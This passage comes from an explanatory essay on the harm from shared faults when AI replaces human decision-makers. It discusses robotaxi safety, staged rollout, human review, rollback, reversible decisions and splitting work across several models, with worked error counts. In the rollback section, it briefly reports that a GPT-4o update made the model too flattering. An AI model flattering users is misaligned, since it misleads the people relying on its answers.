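If a company keeps a much safer car off the road because it fails one of these standards, some people will die who would otherwise have lived. Koopman accepts that his approach might save somewhat fewer lives at first. His objection is strongest when the company has a third option, as Waymo did in Austin, where it could have kept its cars off some streets at certain hours. The lives robotaxis save elsewhere don't justify a harm the company could prevent while still saving those lives.

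The history of airbags suggests that both arguments can be right. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, cite estimates that airbags killed 320 people in the United States up to 2009 and saved about 50,000 from 1975 to 2017. The lives saved were a good reason to keep airbags in cars but not to leave the early designs unchanged, and manufacturers modified them to reduce the danger to people sitting out of position.

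#### Who checks the comparison

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* contrasts two medical analogies. A neurosurgeon compared robotaxis to a treatment so effective that researchers stop the trial early to offer it to everyone. The co-author of a book on self-driving cars argued that regulators would have halted a drug trial that caused so many deaths. The second analogy is weak as it stands, because patients die in many trials, and what matters is whether more die with the drug than without it.

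But drug trials usually have independent monitors who can see the results for both groups, and robotaxis mostly don't. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises the further problem of deciding before release whether a car will be safer than human drivers. Even a good record may not settle this, because a later software update can introduce a major fault, as Koopman notes.

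### Ways to shift the balance

An organisation can change several of the quantities in the break-even calculation, but some of the most popular measures help less than they seem to unless the organisation also finds faults faster.

#### Staged rollout and human review

Suppose that the 40 days in the earlier example consist of 10 days to notice the fault and 30 to repair it, and that the repair works. At 1,000 wrong decisions a day, the organisation notices after 10,000 of them. If it always takes 10,000 wrong decisions to notice, a staged rollout spreads that part of the harm over a longer time without reducing it. The rollout does reduce the harm done during the repair, because fewer copies are failing.

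Meanwhile, the staff keep doing the rest of the work and making their usual errors. The table counts both their errors and the AI's until engineers repair the fault.

| Share of decisions that AI makes at first | Days until someone notices | Errors by AI | Errors by staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| 25% | 40 | 17,500 | 10,500 | 28,000 |
| 5% | 200 | 11,500 | 43,700 | 55,200 |

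Starting with a quarter of the work does better than starting with all of it, but starting with 5% does worse, because the fault takes so long to discover. In practice, the organisation would probably not wait 200 days. If it went from 5% to 100% after two weeks without problems, it would have seen only 700 of the 10,000 failures and would send the fault to everyone.

A small first stage looks better if one event could trigger the fault in every copy. Over the 230 days that the 5% stage lasts, the 1% yearly chance of catastrophe would add about 63,000 errors on average to a full rollout. With only 5% of the work exposed, it would add about 3,000 if the damage shrinks in proportion. But unless someone finds the dangerous fault during that stage, the risk returns when the rollout widens.

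Human review can make small stages work by finding faults sooner. Checking all million decisions at a minute each would take more than 2,000 full-time reviewers. But six or seven people can check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions a day, and they will come across about three wrong ones, whether the AI system makes a million decisions or 50,000. If engineers need 20 examples to recognise the pattern, they will have them in about a week. In the 5% stage, the total then falls from 55,200 errors to about 8,900.

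This depends on whether reviewers recognise errors. The doctors who reviewed the health algorithm's choices corrected little of its bias. Reviewers may do better if they decide each case before seeing the AI system's answer, so that a shared fault shows up as repeated disagreement.

#### Going back

If an update caused the fault, restoring the old version can avoid most of the wait for a repair. In the example, restoring it within a day of noticing the fault would limit the harm to about 11,000 wrong decisions instead of 40,000. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update made the model too flattering.

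Rolling back requires an earlier version without the fault. The software behind Waymo's June 2026 freeway recall dated from March 2022, so going back far enough would have meant giving up four years of other improvements. An organisation that has just replaced people with AI would have to return the work to those people while engineers look for a repair, and it can't do that if it has dismissed them all.

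#### Decisions that can be reversed

A wrongly refused refund does less harm if the company can pay it a month later. This applies to human errors too, so it does not automatically favour AI. AI has an advantage because the company can run the corrected program on stored cases and find everyone the fault affected.

Suppose a bank can reverse 90% of the 80,000 wrong decisions in the earlier example, and reversal removes nine-tenths of the harm from each. The remaining harm equals that of 15,200 unreversed errors. If nobody finds and reverses the staff's errors, they would do that much harm in 76 days, rather than the 400 days needed to match all 80,000. To reverse the decisions, the bank needs to have kept the inputs and to admit mistakes that many customers never noticed.

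#### Several different models

An organisation can split the work between two unrelated models, so that a fault in one affects only half of it. This reduces the largest simultaneous failure, but can increase the number of ordinary errors. Suppose each model has one fault that causes 500 wrong decisions a day, and people notice each fault after 10,000 wrong decisions. They notice after 20 days, and the model makes another 15,000 wrong decisions during the 30-day repair. Each fault therefore causes 25,000 wrong decisions, and the two together cause 50,000, compared with 40,000 for the single model.

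The organisation can recover some of this by giving both models a sample of the same cases and looking into the ones where they disagree. But this won't reveal errors that both models make, and Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same errors.

Spreading the work can even make a very large loss more likely when losses have an infinite average. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) proves this for independent losses that follow the power law above. Using four models instead of one creates four sources of failure, but each model handles a quarter of the work, so its failure has to be four times as severe to do the same damage. If α is 2, failures that severe are 16 times as rare, and the chance of a given very large loss falls to a quarter. If α is 0.7, they are only about 2.6 times as rare, and the chance rises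 by about half. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concludes that people who face such losses gain nothing by pooling them. Companies may therefore find it hard to insure against the worst AI failures.

The result assumes that the damage each model causes depends only on its share of the work. If most of the harm comes from everything stopping at once, as with the 100 hospitals, using several models still helps, because some can keep working when others fail.

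### When each side prevails

Being able to fix every copy at once outweighs the risk of shared failure when people notice failures quickly, a typical repair removes clearly more faults than it adds, and the harm from any one failure is limited and recoverable. The system also has to stay in use long enough to make up for its early errors, and new faults have to appear more slowly than it makes up for old ones. Under these conditions, an AI system can start out several times worse than people and still do less harm over a few years.

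Shared failure outweighs the benefit of repairing every copy at once if nobody recognises the errors and so no repair begins, if repairs add faults as fast as they remove them, or if the expected yearly harm from the added risk of catastrophe exceeds the harm from the ordinary errors that AI prevents. If the catastrophe would be irreversible, low average harm is not enough to justify the risk, because the organisation or the public may not survive to benefit from the repair.

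The same model can meet the conditions in one use and fail them in another. A bank might let AI approve refunds of up to $500, then review a sample every day and reverse the mistakes it finds. A shared fault could then cost the bank at most $500 per refund, and the bank could stop the system as soon as reviewers saw a pattern. If the bank let the same model make irreversible payments of any size, a fault could lose more money in one afternoon than the model had saved in years.
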